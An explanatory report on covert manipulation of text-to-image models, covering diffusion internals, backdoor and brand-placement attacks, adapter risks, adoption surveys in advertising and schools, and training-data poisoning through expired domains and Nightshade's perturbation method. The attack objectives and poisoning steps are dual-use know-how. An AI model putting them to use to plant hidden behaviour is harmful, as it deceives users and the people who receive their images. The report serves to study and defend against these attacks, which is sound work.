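# Hidden manipulation of text-to-image models in advertising, education, healthcare and the creative industries

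## How text-to-image models work and what hidden manipulation means

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Designers, teachers and film studios use these models, and so do many members of the public. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people create more than 3 billion images a week with that company's models alone.

Hidden manipulation of a text-to-image model is a deliberate, undisclosed change that makes the model's output serve someone other than the user, while the model appears normal in ordinary use. A simple example would be a model that draws a chain's logo on coffee cups because the chain paid for it, without the user knowing. Researchers have built working examples in the laboratory, mostly on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Hosted models, which users reach only through a provider's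 service, are much harder to examine from outside.

### From prompt to picture

Most of the experiments concern diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight model. A user might give such a model the prompt "a cup of coffee on a desk".

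The tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a whole number from a fixed vocabulary table. Here that gives roughly one number per word. The number for "coffee" carries no meaning yet. It only identifies an entry in the table, so anyone who edits the table changes which word the rest of the model receives.

The text encoder, a neural network, takes the list of numbers and returns a larger table with one row for each token. These rows carry meaning and depend on context, so "coffee" gets different values after "a cup of" than after "a field of".

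The denoiser, which does most of the computation, takes in a grid of random numbers, the text encoder's table and a counter that marks how far the process has come. It returns a grid of the same size that estimates the noise in the input grid. A scheduler, which is a fixed rule and not a network, removes part of that estimated noise, and the cleaner grid goes back into the denoiser for another round. Rombach and colleagues cite 25 to 1,000 rounds for earlier diffusion models. As the rounds proceed, the outline of a cup appears, then a handle, then the grain of the desk.

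The words steer this process through a calculation called cross-attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q has one row for each position in the picture grid, and K and V each have one row for each token. The product QKᵀ scores every position against every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row, keeps the scores in a manageable range, and the softmax function turns them into weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V then gives each position its own mix of information from the prompt. In the region that is turning into a cup, "cup" and "coffee" can have large weights and "desk" almost none.

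The grid is a latent, a compressed version of the picture that the image decoder turns into pixels in a single pass. With a compression factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64, so the denoiser handles 4,096 positions instead of 262,144. Rombach and colleagues wanted this saving because the strongest models that worked directly on pixels took 150 to 1,000 days of processor time to train, much of it used on detail that nobody can see.

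The starting noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt produces a different cup each time. A single cup with a logo is weak evidence that a model favours a brand. To show that it does, an investigator needs many pictures and a comparison.

### What the model learns

During training the model sees pictures with captions. The training program compresses a picture, adds a known amount of random noise, and has the denoiser guess that noise with the caption as a hint. Rombach and colleagues write the objective, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in this form:

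L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖² ]

- x, which appears only indirectly, is a training picture, and z is its compressed version.
- y is the caption, and τ_θ(y) is the table that the text encoder makes from it.
- ε is the true noise, which the training program draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
- t is the step, drawn at random from 1 to T. A higher t means more noise.
- z_t is the compressed picture after the program has added the noise for step t.
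- ε_θ is the denoiser, and its output is the predicted noise. The subscript θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts.
- ‖…‖² is the squared difference between true and predicted noise, summed over the whole grid.
- E is the expected value, which is the average over pictures, captions, noise and steps.

The model learns what coffee looks like only from the pairs of pictures and captions, not from this formula. If most pictures with "coffee" in the caption show one chain's cup, a denoiser biased towards that cup makes smaller errors, so training strengthens that bias. The effect is the same whether the pictures got into the training data by accident or somebody put them there deliberately.

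### Fine-tuning and adapters

Few users train a model from scratch. Most fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. DreamBooth, a well-known fine-tuning method, teaches Stable Diffusion a particular subject from a handful of pictures and ties it to a unique identifier, so that the subject appears whenever the identifier is in the prompt. This is done openly and is useful to the person who asked for it, but *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that it is technically close to planting hidden behaviour. The difference between a feature and an attack in this field depends largely on whether the user knows about it.

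Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so each new version is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way. They leave the original weight matrix W₀ untouched and learn only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is very small compared with d and k. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million values, while B and A together contain 98,304 when r = 4. B starts as all zeros, so the correction has no effect at the beginning of training. A scaling factor sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues corrected only some of the matrices in the language model GPT-3 at this rank, which cut the file for one adapted version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

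The file that holds B and A is called an adapter, or LoRA. It is a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour, for instance by adding a style or a character. Hu and colleagues tested the method on language models, but it works on any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, and image models have many such layers. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing stock of ready-made adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face, two sites where people share model files.

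A user can keep the adapter separate or merge it by computing W₀ + BA once and saving the result. Merging is convenient because the model then runs at its original speed. The merged matrix has the same dimensions as the original, and no separate adapter file remains. Someone who downloads only the merged file therefore can't work out what changed without the adapter or the original model to compare it with.

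### The forms of hidden manipulation

The best-studied form of hidden manipulation is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains its trigger, which can be a word, phrase, character or meaning. Vice and colleagues illustrate this with two invented companies. X-Co, a fast-food corporation, promises the technology firm Y-Tech more advertising revenue if Y-Tech builds X-Co's brand into its image generator. Prompts containing the word "burger" then tend to produce X-Co burgers, and Y-Tech keeps the branding subtle to avoid a backlash.

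The trigger in this example is an ordinary word because an advertiser wants one that thousands of customers use every day without suspecting anything. An attacker who wants secret control over a model will instead pick a rare character that no one else types.

What an attacker tries to achieve can be written as a formula too. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark that brings nine attack methods into one framework, describe the planting of a backdoor as the minimisation of a weighted sum:

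L = α·L_text + β·L_noise + γ·L_utility

L_text measures how far the altered model's picture for a prompt with the trigger is from the picture the attacker wants. In the coffee example, that could be whatever the clean model would have drawn for "a cup of Brand X coffee on a desk". L_utility measures how far the altered model strays from the clean one on everything else, so a prompt about a bicycle should still give the same bicycle as before. This term keeps the manipulation hidden, because without it the attacker would have a broken model and users would notice. L_noise covers triggers in the starting noise, which the earliest attacks on diffusion models used. Most of the text-to-image attacks in the benchmark set its weight β to zero.

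Lin and colleagues sort the attacker's aims into five kinds. The altered model may return one fixed image, stamp a patch on the picture, replace one object with another (a cat for a dog), impose a style such as Picasso's, or add an object and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Brand placement is most like the last kind, which Lin and colleagues proposed as new in 2025, although Vice and colleagues had put brands into generated images of food two years earlier.

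Data poisoning means placing altered examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. This method can produce a backdoor, but an attacker can also create one by editing the model's parameters, without touching any training data.

Some planted changes need no trigger and can show up on any prompt. For example, a logo might occasionally appear in street scenes, kitchens and portraits. The line between trigger-free manipulation and backdoors is blurry, since a backdoor triggered by a word as common as "person" would activate on a large share of prompts. They still differ in practice, because an investigator can search for the condition that activates a backdoor, while trigger-free manipulation has no such condition.

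### What hidden manipulation is not

Four other problems produce similar headlines and sometimes similar pictures.

Hidden manipulation most closely resembles bias that a model absorbs from its data without anyone intending it. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) reports earlier research in which Stable Diffusion depicted software developers exclusively as men, out of line with real employment figures. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 still showed bias after attempts to filter and reweight its training data. These patterns were unintended, but a manipulator could plant the same ones deliberately. An investigator therefore cannot establish intent from the pictures alone and needs other evidence, such as the training data, the history of the model file or the messages of the people who made it.

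When a user tries to obtain forbidden images, the roles are reversed: the user is the attacker and the provider is the defender. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the usual defences. The company checks each request before it reaches the image model, then checks the inputs and the finished picture. In a test with prompts written to produce prohibited images, 1.09% of attempts on the more precise of the two models still resulted in such an image being shown. The checks cover sexual content, hate, violence and similar violations. A picture of a paper cup with a logo breaks none of these rules, so it would presumably pass. The two problems can overlap, since Lin and colleagues note that a backdoor could also get offensive images past a safety filter.

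A deepfake deceives its audience but not its maker, who asked for a false picture of a real person or event. Hidden manipulation first deceives the person who makes the picture, who may then pass it on in good faith to customers, pupils or patients.

Malicious code in a model file is an ordinary software attack. Some file formats can carry instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. Those instructions might steal passwords or install other software, and they may not affect the pictures the model generates. A backdoor, by contrast, consists only of parameter values, so a virus scan that finds no executable code shows that the file is safe to open but doesn't rule out a backdoor.

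### Who could be the manipulator

Every stage between the raw data and the finished picture has an owner, and each owner controls something different.

- A data supplier controls pictures and captions. This could be a company that sells datasets or anyone who puts images on websites from which developers collect them. The supplier has no say over the training itself or over the rest of the data, and so cannot be sure of the result.
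- A model publisher controls the whole file, including the tokenizer, the text encoder, the denoiser and the decoder, as well as the description that accompanies it. The publisher need not be the original developer. Someone can download a respected model, alter it and upload it again under a similar name.
- An add-on author controls only the matrices B and A. The user then adds them to the model voluntarily, usually for the sake of a style or character that works as promised.
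- A service provider controls everything behind a hosted model, and that includes what happens to the prompt before the model sees it. Prompt rewriting is nothing exotic: Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, blamed the gap between rewriter and image model for some mistakes of earlier systems, such as elephants in pictures that were supposed to have none. A provider could add a brand name to the prompt at this point and leave the model's parameters alone.
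- An insider controls whatever an employer has entrusted to that person, be it a folder of training images or the released file, and may act against the employer's wishes.

The party that profits may not be on this list. In the burger story, X-Co pays Y-Tech to manipulate the model rather than doing so itself.

How an attack works also depends on how much of the system the manipulator can access. Vice and colleagues built separate attacks on the tokenizer, the text encoder and the image generator, each for a different level of access.

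### How researchers measure it

An attacker wants the hidden behaviour to appear reliably and the model's other behaviour to stay the same, so studies report at least one measure for each goal.

The attack success rate is the share of test images in which the attacker's intended content appears under the conditions of the attack. If a researcher makes 100 pictures with the trigger in the prompt and 80 show the intended brand, the rate is 80%. To decide whether an image counts, Lin and colleagues use an image classifier in some cases and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can read images, in others. The rate means little without a baseline, because a clean model also draws famous logos from time to time. Vice and colleagues therefore compare their results with the usual level, and report that their attacks raise the tendency towards the target to more than five times that level.

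For image quality, most studies use the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A recognition network converts each picture into a list of features, and the researcher compares the features of a set of generated pictures with those of a reference set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together within each set, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better, and two sets with identical statistics score zero. FID compares whole sets, so a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand can have practically the same FID as a clean one. A good FID in an attack paper is therefore bad for defenders, because it means the usual quality check did not detect the change.

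The CLIP score measures how closely a picture matches a text. CLIP, a model trained to relate pictures to their captions, turns the picture and the text into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. A higher score means a closer match. Lin and colleagues compute two versions. The benign CLIP score compares pictures from ordinary prompts with those prompts, and the target CLIP score compares pictures from prompts containing a trigger with the attacker's intended description. Even a successful brand attack may barely change how well a picture matches the user's own words, because a picture of a branded cup of coffee on a desk still fits the prompt "a cup of coffee on a desk".

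Lin and colleagues add a preservation rate, the share of triggered pictures that keep the rest of what the user asked for. They also record how long an attack takes and how much poisoned data it needs. The amount of poisoned data gives some idea of whether an outsider could carry out the attack or only someone who controls the training set.

### Which commercial generators the experiments resemble

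Vice and colleagues attacked Stable Diffusion, Kandinsky and DeepFloyd-IF, three diffusion models whose components researchers can inspect. A few years ago, many large commercial services also used diffusion, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* names latent diffusion as that model's method and calls it the "de facto standard approach" for modern image and video models.

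Google's developer documentation, *ImagenModel*, marks all Imagen models for shutdown from as early as June 2026 and directs developers to the Gemini image models, better known as Nano Banana. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* gave 12 May 2026 as the retirement date for DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3.

The clearest case of a commercial generator outside the diffusion family is the one in GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) presents it as a new approach and explains that, unlike DALL-E 3, it is an autoregressive model, which produces a picture piece by piece, basing each piece on the prompt and the pieces before it. The generator may still use diffusion, but the evidence is inconclusive. One of OpenAI's published sample pictures shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion stage to pixels, and Interconnects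 likewise guessed that the draft from an autoregressive first pass goes to a diffusion model.

Less information is available about how the newer systems work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI declined to specify whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 uses diffusion, autoregression or a mixture. OpenAI's system card for the current version, Images 2.5, describes the training data in general terms and omits the architecture. Google describes the architecture of Nano Banana Pro only as "based on Gemini 3 Pro" (*Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card*, 2025), and that of Nano Banana 2 only as based on Gemini 3 Flash (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, 2026). DeepLearning.AI's *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* describes the smaller Nano Banana 2 Lite as a multimodal transformer, but this does not rule out diffusion, since many newer diffusion models also use a transformer as their denoiser.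 When TechRadar published *I tested Google Gemini's new Nano Banana 2.1 image generator against ChatGPT*, Google's current version was 2.1 and its main rival was Images 2.5.

So the commercial models whose makers confirmed diffusion are mostly the ones being phased out. How much this weakens the laboratory evidence depends on the attack. An attack that modifies a separate text encoder may have no direct counterpart in a generator where a single transformer reads the prompt and produces the picture. But poisoned pairs of pictures and captions could in principle teach a false association to any generator that learns from such pairs, whatever its architecture. Experiments on Stable Diffusion cannot show how many poisoned pairs that would take in a model like Images 2.5.

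## How image models reach advertisers, schools, hospitals and studios

How much hidden manipulation could matter outside the laboratory depends on how many people use image generators at work and which intermediaries they reach the model through. Surveys give fairly good estimates of how many advertisers use AI, and rougher ones for teachers. But most of these surveys count any use of AI, so a teacher who asks a chatbot for quiz questions counts the same as one who asks for a picture of a volcano.

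### Advertising

Digiday's *Marketing workflows benefit from AI* reports that 82% of 142 people surveyed at brands and agencies in the fourth quarter of 2025 used generative AI for creative production, more than for any other kind of work. Digiday's definition of generative AI covers text, code and audio as well as images, so the figure includes copywriters who draft slogans with a chatbot. The share who used it to make images is therefore at most 82%.

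A second survey, in Digiday's *Marketers embrace AI for social and retail media*, comes a little closer. In the first quarter of 2026, 49% of more than 100 marketers used AI in social media campaigns, and 57% of those used it to create content. In retail media (ads on retailers' own sites and apps), 42% used AI, and 32% of those, about 13% of the sample or perhaps fifteen people, used it to tailor ad visuals closely to the viewer.

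In Europe the samples are smaller still. Rijo (2026), in *IAB Europe finds 86% use AI for marketing*, found that the headline figure in a September 2026 report by the European trade association for digital advertising came from 50 respondents. Some of the other percentages came from only 29, so one person moves the result by more than three points. The figure in the previous edition (IAB Europe, 2025) was 85% among 95 companies, and Rijo sensibly treats the rise to 86% as no measurable change. The 2025 edition also put content generation at 61%, but that figure again combines text and images. IPA's *The hard stats on where the industry stands with AI* has the highest figure, 95% of advertising businesses in the UK compared with 16% of UK businesses overall, but it too counts any use of AI.

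The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade association, reports that nearly two in three buyers of digital video advertising now use generative AI to make their ads, up from half in 2025 (*Business Outcomes Are Just the Beginning*, 2026). Buyers answered the anonymous 15-minute online survey between 20 February and 13 March 2026, according to MediaPost's *IAB Highlights Agentic Adoption In Video Ad-Spend Report*.

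IAB also estimates the share of video ads involving generative AI at a quarter in 2025 and a third in 2026, and projects 43% for 2027. Its figures for 2025 and 2026 were higher a year earlier. *Half of US Buyers are Using Generative AI* (Cross-Kovoor, 2025) reported around 30% for 2025 and a forecast of 39% for 2026. If the two surveys asked comparable questions, adoption grew more slowly than buyers had expected. The definition of an AI ad is also fairly loose. Beet.TV's *Gen AI Ads* (2026) gives the same 39% forecast, which it credits to the research firm eMarketer, and says that it covers ads "built or enhanced" with generative AI, which could include filmed footage with a retouched sky.

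The best evidence on still pictures is in *AI and Ad Creative* (2026), by the research company Advertiser Perceptions. It interviewed 303 people in the US online between 2 and 12 January 2026, all involved in spending at least $1 million on advertising over the next twelve months. Of these, 63% used AI in their creative assets and another 28% planned to. Among the 190 users, 72% applied it to static images such as banners and social media posts, which is about 137 people, or 45% of everyone interviewed.

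Even this figure includes people who only retouch photographs. When Advertiser Perceptions asked the 190 users how they used AI, 74% said they enhanced existing assets and 38% said they generated entire ones. That 38% is about a quarter of the full sample, and some of them may generate only text or audio, so in early 2026 at most about a quarter of these large American advertisers were producing complete still images with AI. Many more let it change part of a picture. Both groups matter here because a model that extends the background of a real photograph can put a logo on a distant shop front just as well as a model that draws the whole street.

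The sample comes from the company's own panel and its partners, and it leaves out small businesses, which may rely on generators more heavily. Among advertisers who spent less than $25 million, 33% used AI for all their creative assets, compared with 15% of bigger spenders.

The number of pictures each user makes also matters. Selina Sykes, a marketing executive at Unilever, told Digiday that the company's Beauty AI Studio produced an average of 400 assets per product, whereas a campaign used to have 20. Marc Maleh, the technology chief of the agency Huge, said that his designers use image generation and that the creative department's AI tools have moved from pitch decks into production.

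### Schools

The Chartered College of Teaching's *From novelty to normal* puts the use of AI to create images in British primary schools at 55% in 2026, the same as for writing reports and slightly below the 61% for lesson planning. The 55% is more safely read as a share of primary teachers who use AI, which would make the share among all primary teachers lower.

Teachers also use AI to create Social Stories, short descriptions that prepare a child, often an autistic child, for events such as a visit to the dentist. The stories often include pictures that show the child what to expect. A teacher would probably notice a dentist with six fingers but has no particular reason to question the brand of toothpaste on the shelf.

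The larger surveys cover AI of any kind, and their results depend heavily on the wording. THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026) reports a poll of 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff around the world. The 80% includes 22% who had tried generative AI only once or twice. TPT, which ran the poll, is an online marketplace for teaching materials, so its respondents may be more comfortable with digital tools than teachers in general. Langreo (2026), in *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*, puts the share of American teachers using AI at 61% in 2025, up from 34% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. The 61% includes teachers who used AI only "a little".

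Ipsos (2026) asked American schoolteachers on how many days of a typical school week they used AI. For preparation and administrative work, 53% said they used it on at least one day and 44% on none. During lessons, 23% used it on at least one day and 74% on none. Teachers in these schools therefore use AI mostly outside lessons, which gives them time to check a picture before showing it. But a worksheet can stay in use for years, after everyone has forgotten which generator made its pictures.

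Teachers also share materials, for free or through marketplaces such as TPT, so a school where nobody uses AI can still end up with generated pictures that a survey of its staff would not reveal. Teacher surveys also don't cover textbook publishers, who can put one illustration in front of far more pupils than any teacher can.

### Hospitals and studios

The surveys above sampled only advertising professionals and school staff, so their percentages should not be applied to hospitals, game companies or film studios. A general figure for "AI in healthcare" would not help much either, because hospitals also use AI to read scans and write up notes, which does not involve generating images.

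In healthcare, two uses of image generators should be counted separately. One is illustration for patients, such as a leaflet that shows how to hold an inhaler. A nurse or communications officer can make the image with an ordinary hosted model, and a clinician can check it before the patient sees it. This use can reasonably be measured by how many hospitals or staff members make such images.

The other is synthetic data, where a research team generates artificial X-rays or other scans to train or test a diagnostic system. Counting the diagnostic systems that developers trained or tested on such scans would be a better measure than counting staff, because a team of three could generate 100,000 scans in a week and no person would look at most of them. The team also needs a generator that can produce realistic X-rays, which may mean fine-tuning a model on real scans. This extra training step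 creates another opportunity for manipulation.

Advertising and healthcare overlap in health campaigns. Advertiser Perceptions asked 303 respondents when it was most important to disclose AI use, and 52% chose sensitive topics such as health, finance and politics.

In the creative industries, most of the examples in the marketing press concern promotion. Digiday reports that Sony Pictures and Universal Pictures use AI platforms to help launch digital channels and increase engagement, which is different from using generated images in a film. The agency Monks and the chip company Nvidia went further with an experimental 30-second advertisement for the sportswear brand Puma. According to Monks's co-founder Wesley ter Haar, AI agents wrote it, collected the visual references and did the job of the director of photography.

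Surveys of illustrators and game artists also have to account for AI images that never reach the public. A concept artist might generate fifty sketches of a castle, choose one and paint the final version by hand. The artist has used AI but the finished game contains no AI images, so the survey result depends on which of these is measured. A manipulated generator could still have influenced the game, because the artist took the castle's shape from a generated sketch.

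### Four routes to a model

People reach image models by four main routes, and the route determines who has an opportunity to change the model.

The provider of a hosted model controls it, including when a new version replaces the old one. A school that has used the same service for two years may have used several models. Its teachers can save the pictures but not the model, so after a replacement they cannot run the old version again to compare it with the new one.

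Many advertisers instead use a generator built into a platform they already use. Beet.TV reports that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Amazon all expanded their AI-assisted creative tools in the past year. The platform may run its own model or rent one from another company, and it can add instructions to whatever the advertiser types. If it rents the model, two companies can alter the picture, and the advertiser may know of only one. Digiday reports that TikTok has opened its ads platform to AI agents that create and manage campaigns. If an agent also writes the prompts, the advertiser may never see them.

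An organisation that wants more control can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. A hospital might do this to keep patient data in the building. Outsiders then can't change the model unless they break into the hospital's systems, and the hospital can keep the same version for as long as it likes. But it has to trust the file it downloaded. It can't easily tell from the parameters whether someone has manipulated the model, because they are billions of numbers without labels such as "coffee brand". It can compare its file bit by bit with the original publisher's, but this helps only if the publisher still offers the original and was honest.

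Finally, a user can add downloaded adapters to an open-weight model. This appeals to illustrators and game studios, who need the same character or style in hundreds of pictures. Each adapter adds another author. The adapters' corrections are also added together, so with two adapters a weight matrix becomes W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, and the picture depends on the sum. To check every combination of ten adapters, each either on or off, a studio would need 1,024 tests, and more if it also varied their strengths. If a brand name appears on a character's jacket, the studio might suspect the jacket adapter when the cause is the lighting adapter or the base model.

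| Route | Who can change the model | Who can inspect it | Who would notice a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider and its insiders; data suppliers indirectly | The provider, and any auditors it admits; users see only pictures | The provider, if it tests for the change; a user who compares many pictures over time |
| Generator built into an advertising or design platform | The model's provider; the platform can also change prompts and settings, or switch models | The provider, and the platform if it runs its own model; advertisers see only pictures | Staff at either company; an advertiser who reviews many campaigns together |
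| Self-run open-weight model | The publisher, or anyone who uploads an altered copy; after the download, the organisation's own staff | Anyone with the file, though the numbers are hard to interpret | A technical team that compares the file with the original or tests it regularly |
| Open-weight model with adapters | All of the above, plus the author of each adapter and anyone who merges one into the model | Anyone with the separate files; after merging, only someone who also has the original or the adapter | A user who switches adapters off one at a time; otherwise perhaps nobody |

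The table shows who could act or notice, but not whether they do. A small design studio is free to inspect an open-weight model but probably employs nobody who knows how. The provider of a hosted model has the experts, but they work for the company that would profit from a paid brand placement.

It would help to know how many people use each route. Advertiser Perceptions asked what respondents made with AI and whether they disclosed it, but not which generator they used. My best guess is that most teachers and advertisers use hosted models and built-in tools, because these need no installation or special hardware.

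The laboratory experiments mostly used open-weight models, so the evidence is most direct for the two routes where users run the model themselves. Conclusions about the two routes that probably have the most users are inferred from those experiments.

### What a confirmed case would look like

Adoption surveys cannot show whether a company has ever put a deliberately manipulated image model into commercial use, because they rely on what users report, and users would not know about hidden manipulation.

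To confirm a case, an investigator would need to trace a slant in the pictures to a specific change in the data, the model file, an adapter or prompt handling, and show that somebody made the change on purpose and hid it from users. Public suspicion of advertisers doesn't show whether anyone tampered with a model. For example, in a survey of 505 young consumers and 104 advertising executives, IAB (2026) found that 20% of the consumers and 10% of the executives described brands that use AI as "manipulative".

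A rough calculation shows why users might miss a real case. Suppose a clean model puts a certain chain's logo on 2% of its coffee cups and an altered one on 10%, a fivefold increase. A teacher who makes five pictures with the altered model has a 41% chance of seeing the logo at least once. With the clean model the chance is still about 10%, so one logo proves little. The number of pictures needed from each model to tell the two apart is approximately

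n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 10% and 2%, n is about 135. An advertiser who generates 400 assets for one product has enough pictures for this test, but someone has to think of counting the logos, and the test also needs 135 pictures from a clean model. Users of a hosted service usually have no clean version to compare.

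Labels do not fill this gap, because they disclose the use of AI and not whether the model has been manipulated. In the Advertiser Perceptions survey, 33% of those who used AI in their ads always disclosed it, 53% sometimes did and 11% never did. The most common method was a caption such as "Created with AI". IAB's disclosure framework of January 2026 asks for labels on some content, including certain images generated from a prompt, when AI could mislead consumers about what is real. An advertiser could always disclose its use of AI, follow the framework and still publish a picture with a planted brand in it.

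Many users may also look for the cause in the wrong place. Oppenlaender, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions and Realities of Text-to-Image Generation*, surveyed 35 visitors to a Finnish university's public research event in 2022 and judged that 60% had no strong understanding of how the technology works. Thirteen thought that it retrieved pictures through something like a search engine, and only four clearly distinguished between training a model and using it. Someone who believes that the generator searches the web will attribute a branded cup in an image to the number of branded cups online. The sample was small, 69% of it were students, and the public has had years to learn more since. But the mistake is easy to make, and even an expert would consider ordinary bias in the training data before suspecting sabotage.

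A company that discovers a manipulation may prefer to keep quiet about it. An agency would otherwise have to tell its clients that it had delivered altered pictures, and a provider would have to admit that it had lost control of its model or sold influence over it. Either could avoid this by replacing the file and saying nothing. A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has manipulated a commercial image model, though it would not be evidence that somebody has.

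## Manipulation through poisoned training data

Someone with no access to an image model can still change it by altering the pictures and captions used to train it, which many developers collect from the web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the training sets of models like Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 at between 500 million and 5 billion images, far too many for people to look through.

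An attacker can get altered pairs of pictures and captions into a developer's training data by publishing them on a website for the developer's program to copy, or by taking over a web page that is already part of a dataset. Early models took their captions from the alternative text that a site's owner attaches to each picture, so the attacker could write the captions as well. The developer then filters the collection, often with a model such as CLIP that scores how well each caption fits its picture, and discards the pairs with low scores. Altered pairs that score as well as ordinary ones get through. The model then learns to associate what they show with the words in their captions, as it does with any other pair. The attacker can't know in advance how many of the pictures will reach the model.

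### Web addresses whose content changes

Many large image datasets store web addresses instead of images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion addresses with captions, because the pictures would fill several hundred terabytes and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an address may by then lead to a different picture. They used the name "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this.

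The simplest way to poison training data is to buy expired domain names. When a website owner stops paying to renew a domain, anyone can buy the name and put a new picture at the old address. In LAION-400M, a list of links to about 408 million pictures, 0.71% of the data came from expired domains. Carlini and colleagues ranked the domains on sale by cost per picture and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 pictures. Even on the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile.

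To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six domains from each and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message instead of a picture, so they poisoned none of them.

Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases, and made Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe in more than 90%. CLIP doesn't generate pictures, so these figures are weak evidence of how many poisoned pictures it would take to manipulate an image generator. But Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, and developers use CLIP-like models as filters, so a poisoned CLIP could affect a generator indirectly. *ToxicTextCLIP*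 (2025) poisoned CLIP-like models through text, and the effect levelled off at 35 poisoned samples per target image.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one such domain. Its new owner, a domain speculator, served an advertisement in place of every picture. Anyone who downloaded the dataset then would have paired an advertisement with an unrelated caption, though apparently nobody intended to poison a model. The researchers found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M, but the latest copy they checked was from August 2022.

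Their main countermeasure is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The maintainers publish a hash for every picture, and the download program discards pictures that don't match. Six of the datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download program as an option. However, the check also discards many pictures that are probably harmless. Of the 3.3 million pictures in the smaller dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. A looser fingerprint would keep them, but an attacker could design a picture to match it. Hashes also don't protect against pictures that were already poisoned when the maintainers compiled the list.

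Wikipedia has a related problem, because attackers can predict when its regular snapshots will copy each article and edit the article just before then. Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order or holding back a snapshot until moderators have had time to undo malicious edits.

### Nightshade

Researchers at the University of Chicago introduced Nightshade in 2023 to give artists a deterrent against developers who ignore requests not to use their work. At the time, most researchers assumed that poisoning a large image model would take millions of pictures, because attacks on image classifiers could require poisoning 20% of the training data.

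Shan and colleagues argued that the number of poisoned images should be compared with the number of images for the targeted concept, not with the whole dataset, because a model learns each concept from only a small part of the data. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Even "dog" appeared with only about 0.1%. A model also learns about dogs from related words such as "puppy", but when the researchers included these, over 92% of concepts still had less than 0.2% of the images each.

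They first tried plain mislabelling, pairing pictures of cats with captions about dogs. For a model trained from scratch on a million pairs, the average concept had 2,260 related clean pictures. Adding 500 mislabelled ones made the model draw the wrong thing 77% of the time according to a CLIP classifier, and 82% according to human judges. With 1,000, the figures were 92% and 98%. But a filter that compared pictures with captions caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs, though it also discarded 10% of the clean data. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) also notes that the mismatch makes such pairs easier to detect.

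Nightshade hides the mismatch inside the picture. To turn dogs into cats, the program selects captions that the text encoder places close to the word "dog". It then has an open-weight model generate typical pictures of cats, which serve as targets. Finally, it takes a real photograph x that fits one of the dog captions and searches for a small change δ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

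‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

F is the part of an image model that converts a picture into features, and x_a is one of the cat pictures. The first term moves the dog photograph's features towards those of the cat. ‖δ‖ estimates how visible the change is to a person, p is the permitted limit, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. A person still sees a dog with a matching caption, but the model receives features close to those of a cat. Each picture took 94 seconds to process on one graphics card.

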